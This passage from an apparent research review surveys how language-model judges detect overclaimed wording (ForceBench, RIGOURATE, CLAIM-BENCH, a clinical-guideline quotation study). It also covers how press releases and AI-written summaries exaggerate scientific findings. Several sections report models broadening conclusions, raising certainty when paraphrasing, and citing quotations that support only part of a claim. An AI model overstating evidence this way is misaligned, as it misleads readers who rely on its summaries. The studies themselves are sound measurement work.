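Two of the four pairs are violations, so the violation rate is 50 per cent. The gaps add up to 1, so force sensitivity is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. If the judge had scored the second overclaim 0 instead of 0.5, force sensitivity would be 0.375 and the violation rate would still be 50 per cent.

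A tie counts as a violation because a system that ranks or repairs claims can't use it to choose the warranted wording. A pair also counts as a violation, with a gap of zero, if the judge refuses to answer or returns something the scoring program can't read.

### Asking about support and asking about warrant

Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash on 17 May 2026. They sent each claim in a separate request, so no judge received both claims of a pair together. With 198 pairs, the four judges produced 792 results for each prompt.

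The ordinary prompt contained the question "Does the cited passage support the claim?" and the five labels described earlier, from "fully supported" to "irrelevant". With this prompt, the judges failed to prefer the warranted claim in 374 of the 792 cases, or 47.2 per cent. A second prompt contained instructions to identify the strongest claim that the passage warrants and decide whether the given claim exceeds it. With the second prompt, these failures fell to 194, or 24.5 per cent.

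The second prompt also named the five axes used to build the pairs, which might have given the judges the answer. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a version that left the axes out and asked only whether the passage licenses the claim exactly as worded. The violation rate was again 24.5 per cent. A control prompt with irrelevant criteria, such as fluency and citation placement, produced a rate of 50.9 per cent.

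| Method | Violation rate | Force sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, ordinary support prompt | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Judges, warrant prompt with axes | 24.5% | 0.754 |
| Judges, warrant prompt without axes | 24.5% | 0.753 |
| Judges, irrelevant criteria | 50.9% | 0.480 |
| Presence of a citation | 100% | 0 |
| Names shared with the passage | 36.4% | 0.066 |
| Words shared with the passage | 32.8% | 0.066 |
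| Simple rules for stronger wording | 29.8% | 0.156 |
| Word overlap with penalties for each axis | 23.2% | 0.248 |

Both warrant prompts improved the results of all four judges. They differ from the ordinary prompt in their scale as well as their questions, because they allow only two scores, 1 for a claim within the evidence and 0 for anything else. The scale can't explain the improvement, because fewer possible scores make ties more likely, which should have raised the violation rate. The prompt with irrelevant criteria used the same labels as the warrant prompts, yet its violation rate was twice as high. Some of that difference may come from the irrelevant criteria distracting the judges, so the drop from 47.2 per cent is the safer measure of the gain.

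The last five rows of the table are simple programs that don't use a language model. The best of them scores a claim by the number of words it shares with the passage, then subtracts points if the claim drops a visible limit, for example by changing "may" to "will" or a range to a single figure. Its violation rate of 23.2 per cent is slightly lower than the judges' best. But Wang and colleagues wrote its rules to match the benchmark's axes, and it depends on explicit cues in the wording. It failed on 43.6 per cent of the pairs about time and 35 per cent of those about numerical precision, which implies a rate of about 13 per cent across the other three axes together.

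Word matching also has an advantage in the scoring. An overlap score can take many values, so two claims are less likely to tie, and a tie counts as a violation. Random scores on a fine scale would violate the ordering in about half of the pairs, while random choices between two equally likely scores would do so in three-quarters. A violation rate of 47.2 per cent is therefore much better than chance for a judge using a three-point scale, but close to chance for a word-matching program.

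Still, counting the words each claim shares with the passage puts two-thirds of the pairs in the right order, which is a weakness of the benchmark. The overclaims tend to depart from the passage's wording, for instance by replacing "associated with" with "results in". A judge could use the same clue without weighing the evidence.

With the ordinary prompt, the judges did best on overclaims about causal relation and had more trouble with those about certainty, time and numerical precision. Wang and colleagues attribute this to wording, since a step from association to cause usually changes the verb. The causal pairs may also be easier because none of their 40 overclaims is graded subtle, compared with 16 of the 40 about numerical precision.

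### Ties, reversals and double rejections

A violation rate counts both pairs where the judge prefers the overclaim and pairs where it sees no difference. Wang and colleagues do not report the two separately, but they can be calculated from the published totals for the prompts with only two scores. When the prompt named the axes, 792 − 194 = 598 pairs were in the right order, and each contributed a gap of 1. A tie contributes 0 and a reversal −1. The gaps add up to 0.754 × 792, or about 597, which is one less than 598, so there was one reversal. The other 193 violations were ties or unreadable answers.

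The same arithmetic gives two reversals for the prompt without axes and nine for the prompt with irrelevant criteria. When these judges fail, they almost always give the two claims the same label.

A tie can mean that the judge accepted both claims or rejected both, and the totals do not separate these cases. A judge that accepts both misses the overclaim, while one that rejects both catches it but also wrongly rejects a claim that the passage supports. Wang and colleagues grant that rejecting both may be safer, but they count it as a failure because it cannot help a writer find the warranted wording. Judges given the warrant prompts accepted at most 24.5 per cent of the overclaims, and the true figure could be much lower if many ties were double rejections.

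*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) shows why a test needs warranted claims as well as overclaims. It scores valid and invalid causal claims separately. On its simplest level, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, rejected 96 per cent of the invalid claims but accepted only 40 per cent of the valid ones. A test with only invalid claims would have made it look like an excellent judge.

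When there are only two scores, force sensitivity is the share of warranted claims that the judge accepts minus the share of overclaims that it accepts. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 gives balanced accuracy, the measure used for LLM-AggreFact. The warrant prompt with axes has a balanced accuracy of about 88 per cent, if each pair with an unreadable answer counts as half right. The same answers give a violation rate of 24.5 per cent, which sounds much worse because one wrong verdict out of two is enough for a violation. The violation rate is therefore roughly twice the average error rate per claim.

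The ordinary prompt allows half-point scores, so its reversals can't be calculated this way. If reversals were as rare as with the other prompts, the scores in about three-quarters of the 418 correctly ordered pairs differed by only half a point. Typically, the judge would call the warranted claim "fully supported" and the overclaim "partially supported". ForceBench counts that as a success, but a system that accepts partially supported claims would still publish the overclaim.

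These figures don't measure how often judges miss overclaims in everyday use. Wang and colleagues chose passages whose limits are easy to see, and each item pairs one English claim with one passage. They ran each test once, using four models that newer ones have since surpassed. The effect of the question's wording is large enough to hold up despite most of these limitations, but the exact error rates probably apply only to those four models.

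### A later test with harmless edits

A judge could do well on ForceBench by marking down any unfamiliar wording, because the benchmark has no pairs in which the wording changes but the strength stays the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues added such pairs in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026). Their August test has 246 edits that strengthen a claim and 96 that change only its formatting, register or clause order. Three human annotators decided which sentence in each pair claimed more than the evidence supported, without knowing which sentence had been edited.

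Seven judges, most of them small or inexpensive models, gave each sentence a graded score. For each judge, Chen and colleagues then chose a cut-off score that kept its verdict unchanged for at least 90 per cent of the harmless edits. On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same for 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9 per cent of the strengthened claims.

| Edit | Share that changed the verdict |
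|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | 44.5% |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a standing property | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | 21.0% |
| Harmless: reorder the clauses | 8.4% |
| Harmless: use a more formal register | 5.3% |
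| Harmless: change the formatting | 2.9% |

Judges noticed a removed hedge less often than any other change, which fits ForceBench's result for certainty. Chen and colleagues conclude that judges notice more often when a claim is changed to cover more cases (38.3 per cent) than when it is changed to say something stronger about the same cases (26.2 per cent). All seven judges showed this pattern. The paper puts dropped conditions in the second group, although a claim without its conditions also covers more cases. Moving them to the first group would widen the difference, to about 38 against 22 per cent.

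The 31.9 per cent isn't directly comparable with ForceBench's rates, because in ForceBench any difference in score counts, while here the verdict has to cross a cut-off, in either direction. The judges' rates ranged from 56.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.3 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Even with the randomness setting at zero, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same item the same grade only 41 per cent of the time, which is a reason to distrust any test that runs each item once. The paper's abstract reports how the two groups of edits respond to pressure for accuracy, but Chen and colleagues had not run that experiment.

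### Building a test for another field

Someone testing a judge on their own material can start with about 40 passages per axis from the documents the judge will see. A diabetes charity, for example, might use trial reports. If a trial found that a diet lowered blood sugar in adults over 12 weeks, the warranted claim includes "over 12 weeks" and the overclaim omits it. With 40 pairs and a violation rate near 25 per cent, chance can move the result by about 13 percentage points either way, so small differences between axes or models mean little.

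A language model can draft the pairs. Chen and colleagues told theirs to make exactly one edit, change no numbers or names and keep the length within 10 per cent. A model from a second family checked the drafts, and the judges came from a third, to keep models from grading their own family's work. The drafting model still padded supposedly harmless edits with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim, and three revisions of the prompt did not stop it. A program that searched for a fixed list of such phrases largely solved the problem.

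People who know the field should then decide which claim in each pair is too strong, without being told which is which, and quote the words that go too far. A judge prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of quotations in clinical answers, distinguishes claims that overstate a point in the quotation from claims that add a point not in it. This distinction is useful for filtering the pairs, because those with an added point belong in a different test.

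The judge's prompt should ask whether the evidence warrants the claim. It could borrow the label "overstated" from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), which applies it to claims where the results support "only a weaker or narrower version". The prompt in that paper also says that repeating an opinion does not count as evidence for it. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, has the judge rate support and strength separately, with "understated" as one of the options for strength. That option matters if the judge will guide rewriting, because a writer could avoid penalties by hedging everything if the judge penalises only overclaims.

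A list of which documents have replaced which can supply test items for claims that go out of date, such as references to technical standards or treatment guidelines. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) used such a list to test whether four judges notice that a cited document is no longer in force. Judges given a correct list did almost as well as a simple lookup. With some entries deleted, they caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they had from the documents' texts alone, usually without comment. When the list came with a warning that it was unverified or had gaps, three judges largely returned to their text-only results, including the false alarms. A tester who plans to give a judge a reference list should therefore include some cases where the list is wrong.

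The results are most useful as four counts: pairs where the judge accepts only the weaker claim, only the stronger one, both, or neither. Running every item several times shows how much of each count is noise. Scoring the pairs by word overlap alone is also useful, because if that ranks the weaker claim higher in most pairs, the overclaims need rewriting before the judge's score is informative.

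## Grading overstatement in papers, press releases and summaries

A press release and the paper it describes state the same finding, so researchers can compare the two claims without having to write test examples. They did this by hand long before language models could help. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories that followed.

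Coders rated the main causal statement in each text on a seven-level scale. The two lowest levels are for texts that mention no relation or say there is none. The other five run from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A press release counted as exaggerated if it ranked higher than its paper. The coders treated advice to readers and conclusions about people from animal or cell research in a similar way.

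| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from correlational research | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger conclusion about people from non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release. This does not prove that the press releases caused it, since a striking finding could tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Of the press releases with inflated causal claims, 57 per cent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported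 that inflated causal claims in press releases became less common after the 2014 study.

These rates measure exaggeration against the paper's wording, not its data. If a paper turns a correlation into a cause and the press release repeats it, the press release counts as accurate. This probably happens often. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier and found causal claims in the conclusions of 31 per cent of 81,132 abstracts. Some of those claims may be warranted, and the classifier makes mistakes, but Sumner and colleagues also thought their own figures were likely to be underestimates because they took the paper's wording as the baseline.

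### Automating the comparison

*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) turned this coding into a test for software. It combined data from the 2014 study with data from *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the study on press releases from 2014 and 2015. Each of the resulting 663 pairs contains the main conclusion from an abstract and the matching sentence from its press release.

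They reduced the scale to four levels: no relationship (0), correlation (1), conditional causation, as in "might increase" (2), and direct causation (3). A press release exaggerates if its level is higher than the abstract's and downplays if it is lower. By this rule, 144 press releases exaggerated, 113 downplayed and 406 did neither.

Wright and Augenstein tried two methods. In one, a model read both sentences and predicted the label directly. In the other, it graded each sentence separately and a program compared the grades. They scored both methods with F1, which combines how many of a label's items the model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label, and averaged the result over the three labels. The best scores were 47 out of 100 for direct prediction and 61 for comparing grades. The grading method had far more training data, but it reached 57 with only 200 graded sentences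 and 100 labelled pairs. It also had an easier task, because the labels were derived from grades, and wrong grades still give the correct label if their order is right.

The models were worst at telling conditional claims from direct ones, such as "might increase" from "increases". They did best when both sentences were correlational. Five years later, Chen and colleagues' judges similarly detected removed hedges less often than any other change.

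Grading is easier when all the sentences come from one kind of text. The classifier in *Causal Language in Observational Studies*, trained on 3,061 sentences from the conclusions of abstracts, reached an F1 of 89 on a similar four-level scale. Wright and Augenstein's best graders scored about 65 on press releases and 67 on abstracts. A good score on isolated sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model can compare a paper with what someone else wrote about it.

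Reports can differ from their papers in certainty, generality and sensationalism as well as in causal strength. For *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had people label 800 pairs of findings for all four. The pairs came from SPICED, a collection of matched findings from papers, news and tweets that Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) built for *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*. About a third of the news reports were more certain than the paper, 42.5 per cent were more general and 14.2 per cent made a stronger causal claim. Among tweets, 67.4 per cent were more general than the paper. The three language models in the study did worse than much smaller models trained for the task, but all three are now long out of date.

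### Summaries that broaden a finding

Language models now write many of these reports. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned statements about the participants into statements about a whole category of people or things, changed the past tense to the present, or turned descriptions into recommendations.

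For example, one abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds a claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion by these criteria. When models were simply asked to summarize the abstracts, the number rose to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 46 for DeepSeek, but only to 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The errors mostly made conclusions broader. Llama broadened 71 and narrowed two. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models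 might compare better with press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make models more likely to produce them, just as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it more. They did not test this explanation.

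All these counts are of grammatical changes, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were warranted. One study found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats, and a summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them. A strict reader would object to the present tense, but many people use it to summarise research without meaning to claim more. The counts also exclude overclaims that don't change the tense or subject, such as replacing "may" with "will".

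A model that writes broad summaries may also accept them when judging. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated scientific conclusions, including generics (unquantified statements about a whole category), higher than both laypeople and experts did. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or a scientific consensus. That knowledge can make a high rating reasonable, but a model judging whether a claim exceeds its evidence has to use only the evidence it is given.

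### Changes in certainty

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how rewriting affects certainty. Five models paraphrased 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the findings as news for *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in simple language for patients.

If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, from 0 to 1, then the change from an original $x_o$ to a model's version $x_M$ is

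$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o).$$

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which $\delta$ is not zero. Older classifiers that scored one text at a time rated nearly everything as highly certain, so Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini compare each original with its rewrite. They labelled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", did not tell the model which was the original, and had it choose from five answers ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B". The model then compared the texts again in the opposite order. If both answers favoured the same text, the weaker preference counted, and if they favoured different texts, the result was a tie. In a check with 129 people, the model's answers matched the average human rating better than a typical individual's did.

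| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
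| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The percentages include slight changes and some errors by the judge. By the same measure, human-written news reports differed from their papers in 23.9 per cent of cases. If the judge errs about as often on both kinds of text, its errors cannot explain most of the models' rates for news.

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In the scientific tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain originals more certain, but made only 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones less certain. The imbalance therefore does not arise only because cautious sentences have more room to become certain. For whole abstracts, increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, though Belem and colleagues have not checked that version of the measure against human ratings.

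Larger models still changed the certainty of findings when they rewrote them as news. Claude Opus 4.7 did so for 55.7 per cent of findings and GPT-5.4 for 46.1 per cent. But GPT-5.4 raised certainty in only 15.1 per cent of cases, so it must have lowered it in 31 per cent, about twice as many. Many of these models raise certainty more often than they lower it, but not all do, and a model that more often lowers it will understate well-supported findings.

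Repeated paraphrasing can make overstatement more common. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences once, 20 per cent became more certain than the original. After four more rounds of paraphrasing its own output, 40 per cent were more certain. The share that became less certain stayed roughly level for all the models, so the errors did not cancel out. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. The radiology sentences contain about three times as many hedges and similar markers per 100 words as the scientific findings, which may give a model more to remove on each pass.

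Belem and colleagues also tried adding instructions to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the original's certainty. Together, these lowered the average rate of distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news. In the paraphrases, the share with increased certainty fell from 26.7 to 19.4 per cent, about equal to the share with decreased certainty. Only the instruction about certainty corrected this imbalance. A general request for accuracy made things worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, so it is probably better to name the property to preserve.

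The two studies disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76 per cent lower odds of a broad conclusion at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, and they recommend a low setting. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word, as a model does at a temperature of zero, increased distortion, mostly toward greater certainty. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a writer can't rely on a low temperature to prevent overclaims in general.

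### Scoring a paper against its own evidence

All of these methods compare one text with another, so they would miss an overclaim in the paper itself. *RIGOURATE* instead compares the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its main body. The researchers built their dataset in four steps.

1. They collected 872 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences with public peer reviews, ICLR and NeurIPS. They kept only papers to which every reviewer had given the same overall score.
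2. A panel of eight AI models voted on which sentences in the abstract and introduction state the paper's own contributions. This gave 10,641 claims.
3. The panel selected supporting sentences, figures and tables from the main body.
4. Each model scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (overstated), using the selected evidence. It then scored the claim again with each peer review as extra context. For the test set, the reference score is the average of all these scores.

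The third step may miss sentences that limit a claim, because the panel's instructions asked for sentences that support it. Suppose an abstract says that a method works on all languages, but the paper reports good results in English and a failure in Finnish. The English results are the obvious choice under those instructions, but the Finnish result shows that the abstract overclaims.

To measure how well other models reproduce the reference scores, the researchers used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). For model scores $x$ and reference scores $y$, with means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and ordinary correlation $\rho$, it is

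$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}.$$

A CCC of 1 means that every model score equals its reference score. Unlike ordinary correlation, CCC is lowered by a constant error. Suppose the reference scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a model scores every claim exactly 0.2 too high. The correlation is still 1, but the CCC is 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.67.

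| Model | CCC | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 0.493 | 0.204 | 0.587 |
| Ovis2-34B | 0.493 | 0.154 | 0.509 |
| DeepSeek-R1, text only | 0.463 | 0.201 | 0.544 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained for the task | 0.323 | 0.237 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text | 0.529 | 0.156 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on text and images | 0.578 | 0.153 | 0.649 |

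GPT-5 mini and Ovis2-34B both reached a CCC of 0.493, the best result without training. GPT-5 mini's scores followed the reference more closely in relative terms, while Ovis2-34B's were closer in absolute terms. The small Qwen model did better than both after training on the panel's scores. Including figures and tables also helped, which makes sense because they contain much of the evidence in a machine-learning paper.

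### Agreement with a panel of models

The reference scores come from a panel of eight AI models, which may be wrong about which claims are overstated. A high CCC shows only that a model agrees with this panel. Training can raise the CCC by teaching a model to score as the panel does, including where the panel is mistaken. One panel member is a larger model related to the trained Qwen model, so the two may have shared mistakes even before training. The researchers showed that no single panel member had much influence on the average, but all eight could still make the same errors.

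Two parts of the process involve people. As a check, two evaluators with PhD-level training rated 30 claims each, and they agreed fairly well with the panel. The process also uses peer reviews, which could add expert criticism that the models would not have produced. But adding a review raised the average score by only 0.028, and the scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79.

Reviews raised 73 per cent of the scores that were initially below 0.3 and lowered 79 per cent of those above 0.7. The researchers interpret this as better calibration, but it could also be regression to the mean. If an extreme score is partly due to chance, a second attempt will usually be less extreme, even without a review. Scoring the claims twice without a review would show how much of the change comes from the reviews.

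The scoring instructions also mix exaggerated wording with other faults, because the model has to mention insufficient experiments, missing experimental details and unstated limitations in its justification. A paper with poorly described methods might therefore get a high score for a modestly worded claim.

The case study mentioned earlier tests the effect of wording more directly because it changes nothing else. Its claims are about how training moves embeddings, the numerical representations of words and sentences, toward a central point.

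| Wording of the claim, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that the movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.1 |
| "We find" that the embeddings move toward the origin | 0.2 |
| A "consistent" movement, which "clarifies under-represented regions" | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that the embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The scores rise in the expected order, so the trained model responds to the claim and not only to the quality of the paper. But the versions differ in more than strength. The third adds a claim about under-represented regions, which a model could reject as new content, and ForceBench's reviewers removed pairs for that reason. Four sentences about one paper are also too few to show how often the model gets the order right. The team says a high score should lead to closer human review, not to rejection of the paper.

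### Finding the evidence in a long paper

In the scoring tests, each model received evidence that the panel had selected. A checker working on a new paper has to find the evidence itself, and may flag a warranted claim if it overlooks a key experiment or accept an overclaim if it overlooks a limitation.

*Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this step with CLAIM-BENCH, a set of 100 AI and machine-learning papers in which researchers had marked the claims and linked each one to its evidence. Six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the full papers and tried to do the same. Precision is the share of a model's selections that the researchers had also marked, and recall is the share of the researchers' selections that the model found.

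At their best, the models had a precision of 0.39 to 0.66 for claims but only 0.25 to 0.42 for evidence, which means that more than half of the passages each model offered as evidence were ones the annotators had not marked. Recall for evidence was 0.49 to 0.69, so the models also missed about a third to a half of the passages the annotators had marked. Some of these errors may be reasonable choices, since several passages can support the same claim and the annotators themselves often chose different ones.

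Javaji and colleagues compared three ways of prompting models to identify claims and evidence in papers: asking for both in a single request, asking for the claims and then for all the evidence together, and asking for the claims and then for the evidence on each claim separately. The last method found the most evidence but also returned many more claim-evidence pairs. Claude returned 639, compared with 174 when it looked for the evidence on all the claims together. With a single request for both, recall fell as the papers got longer, especially for the smaller models.

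The prompts also asked whether the evidence justified each claim, but the benchmark's scores cover only the search for claims and evidence. All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may well search better. *RIGOURATE*'s specialised search model, tested later, ranked a relevant passage at or near the top for most claims, but its first 20 results contained only about half of the supporting passages, partly because the average claim had more than 20.

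## Checking cited answers and research reports

An AI-written answer with citations should be easier to check than a long paper, because each citation points to the text that should support the claim beside it. The checker still has to extract the claims from the answer, find the passages in the cited documents that are relevant to each claim, and judge whether they support it. Each step can lose information that affects the verdict.

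### What each step can lose

A checker that extracts claims from a report can drop their hedges. If the report says that a drug prevents seizures "but only in children" and the checker extracts only the first part, it will flag an overclaim that the writer did not make. In the extraction instructions for *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call dropping the hedge "the worst possible error" and tell the model to skip a conclusion if it cannot keep the hedge.

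Many checkers then split each claim into smaller ones. They usually accept the original claim if the document entails every part, a rule that *CLATTER* (2025) includes in its prompts. Splitting helps when a sentence mixes sound and unsound parts. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of splitting, reports that the most common error on SciFact was accepting a compound claim because most of its parts had support, even though the evidence contradicted one of them. Checking the parts separately revealed the contradiction.

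But splitting a claim into parts can also hide an overclaim in how the parts combine. Suppose a report says that a drug prevents seizures without making patients drowsy. One trial found that a high dose prevented seizures, and another found that a low dose did not make patients drowsy. Each half of the claim passes because a trial supports it, but neither trial shows that any single dose does both.

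Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested an extreme case with summaries of books and television episodes. They kept the events in each summary but changed the order, so that one event seemed to cause another. In their example, a man is violent, the couple break up, and the woman later goes out with someone else. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence. FActScore, a widely used 2023 method that checks a text fact by fact, scored 50.45 with GPT-4o mini at telling true summaries from altered ones, where 50 is chance. The same model scored 64.23 when it judged each summary as a whole, which is still poor. Newer models may do better, but a better model would not fix the fact-by-fact method, because every fact it checks is true.

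The search for evidence can miss a limitation, as it can in a long paper. The checker also needs a rule for which claims each citation covers. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the September 2026 study of quotations in clinical answers, a citation covers only the claim just before it. By that rule, 49.6 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had a citation. The figure would have been 86.3 per cent if a citation could cover up to five claims, because the model tended to put citations at the end of an answer.

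Even with the right evidence, a judge may check only the most prominent part of a claim. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) altered claims about clinical trials, tables and charts so that the evidence still supported the main statement, and the error was visible only when several parts of the evidence were combined. All eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false ones. On charts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected 87.3 per cent of the ordinary false claims but 60.6 per cent of the altered ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected 92.5 and 87.7 per cent. Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help, but explaining how the facts fit together did. When told to split each claim and require support for every part, Gemini rejected more of the altered claims, but also more of the sound ones.

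### Quotations that support part of a claim

The clinical study counts how many claims pass each check when models are given the evidence. GPT-4o mini generated 222 questions from four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Fourteen models answered them in two or three sentences, using the same guideline sections, and had to follow each clinical claim with a short word-for-word quotation. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the section, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged how much of the claim it supported. The table shows seven of the models.

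| Model | Claims | With an accurate quotation | Fully supported by it | Fully supported after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
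| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Small models such as GPT-4.1 mini often gave no quotation or misquoted the guideline. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately for 98.0 per cent of its claims. The quotation supported at least part of the claim for 97.7 per cent of them, but the whole claim for only 37.1 per cent. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation includes the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting week.

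Opus 5 tends to put several details into one sentence. Just over half of its claims with an accurate quotation had 35 words or more, compared with 29 per cent of GPT-5.4's. The quotations fully supported 59 per cent of Opus 5's claims under 25 words, but only 28 per cent of the long ones. Length does not explain the whole gap between the models, since the quotations fully supported 72 per cent of GPT-5.4's long claims.

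The instruction to give a "SHORT" quotation also contributed. When the researchers asked instead for one that supports "EVERY point the claim makes", Opus 5's rate rose to 54.0 per cent. Some of that rise may be due to chance, since three runs with the original instructions gave 37.1, 43.4 and 43.2 per cent.

Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections that the model had already read. When a quotation supported a claim except for an added detail, the researchers had DeepSeek V4 Flash search those sections for a passage that states the detail. It found one for 316 of Opus 5's claims, which raised the share with full support from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. The true share may be somewhat lower because no second judge confirmed that the new passages supported the claims, although a program confirmed that they were in the guidelines word for word.

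### Poor quotations and real overclaims

Those 316 claims exceed their quotations but apparently not the guidelines, so whether they are overclaims depends on which of the two counts as the evidence. A reader who sees only the quotation can't verify such a claim, but a fuller quotation would fix that. A claim that exceeds the guideline itself needs weaker wording.

The judge also recorded how each claim without full support went beyond its quotation. For Opus 5, 347 claims added a detail, 40 made a statement stronger (such as changing "should" to "must"), nine widened its scope (such as from patients with diabetes to all patients) and five turned an association into a cause. The last three types account for 54 of Opus 5's 645 accurately quoted claims, or about 8 per cent. Across all 14 models, the judge found 2,725 claims that added a detail, 293 that made a statement stronger, 115 that widened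 its scope and 12 that turned an association into a cause. The last three types account for about 6 per cent of the 7,049 accurately quoted claims.

These counts are rough. Each claim received only one label, so a claim labeled as adding a detail may also have inflated strength that wasn't counted. Two other judges, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3, found 22 and 20 cases of inflated strength in Opus 5's answers instead of 40. The researchers searched for better quotations only where a detail was missing, so firmer wording elsewhere in a guideline might justify some of the other 54 claims.

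The task also made overclaims fairly easy to avoid. Each question had an answer in a known section, and the committee that wrote the guideline had already weighed the research. A research agent, a model that searches for sources and writes a long report with citations, has to weigh the research itself.

### Why a claim can pass against each source and fail against all of them

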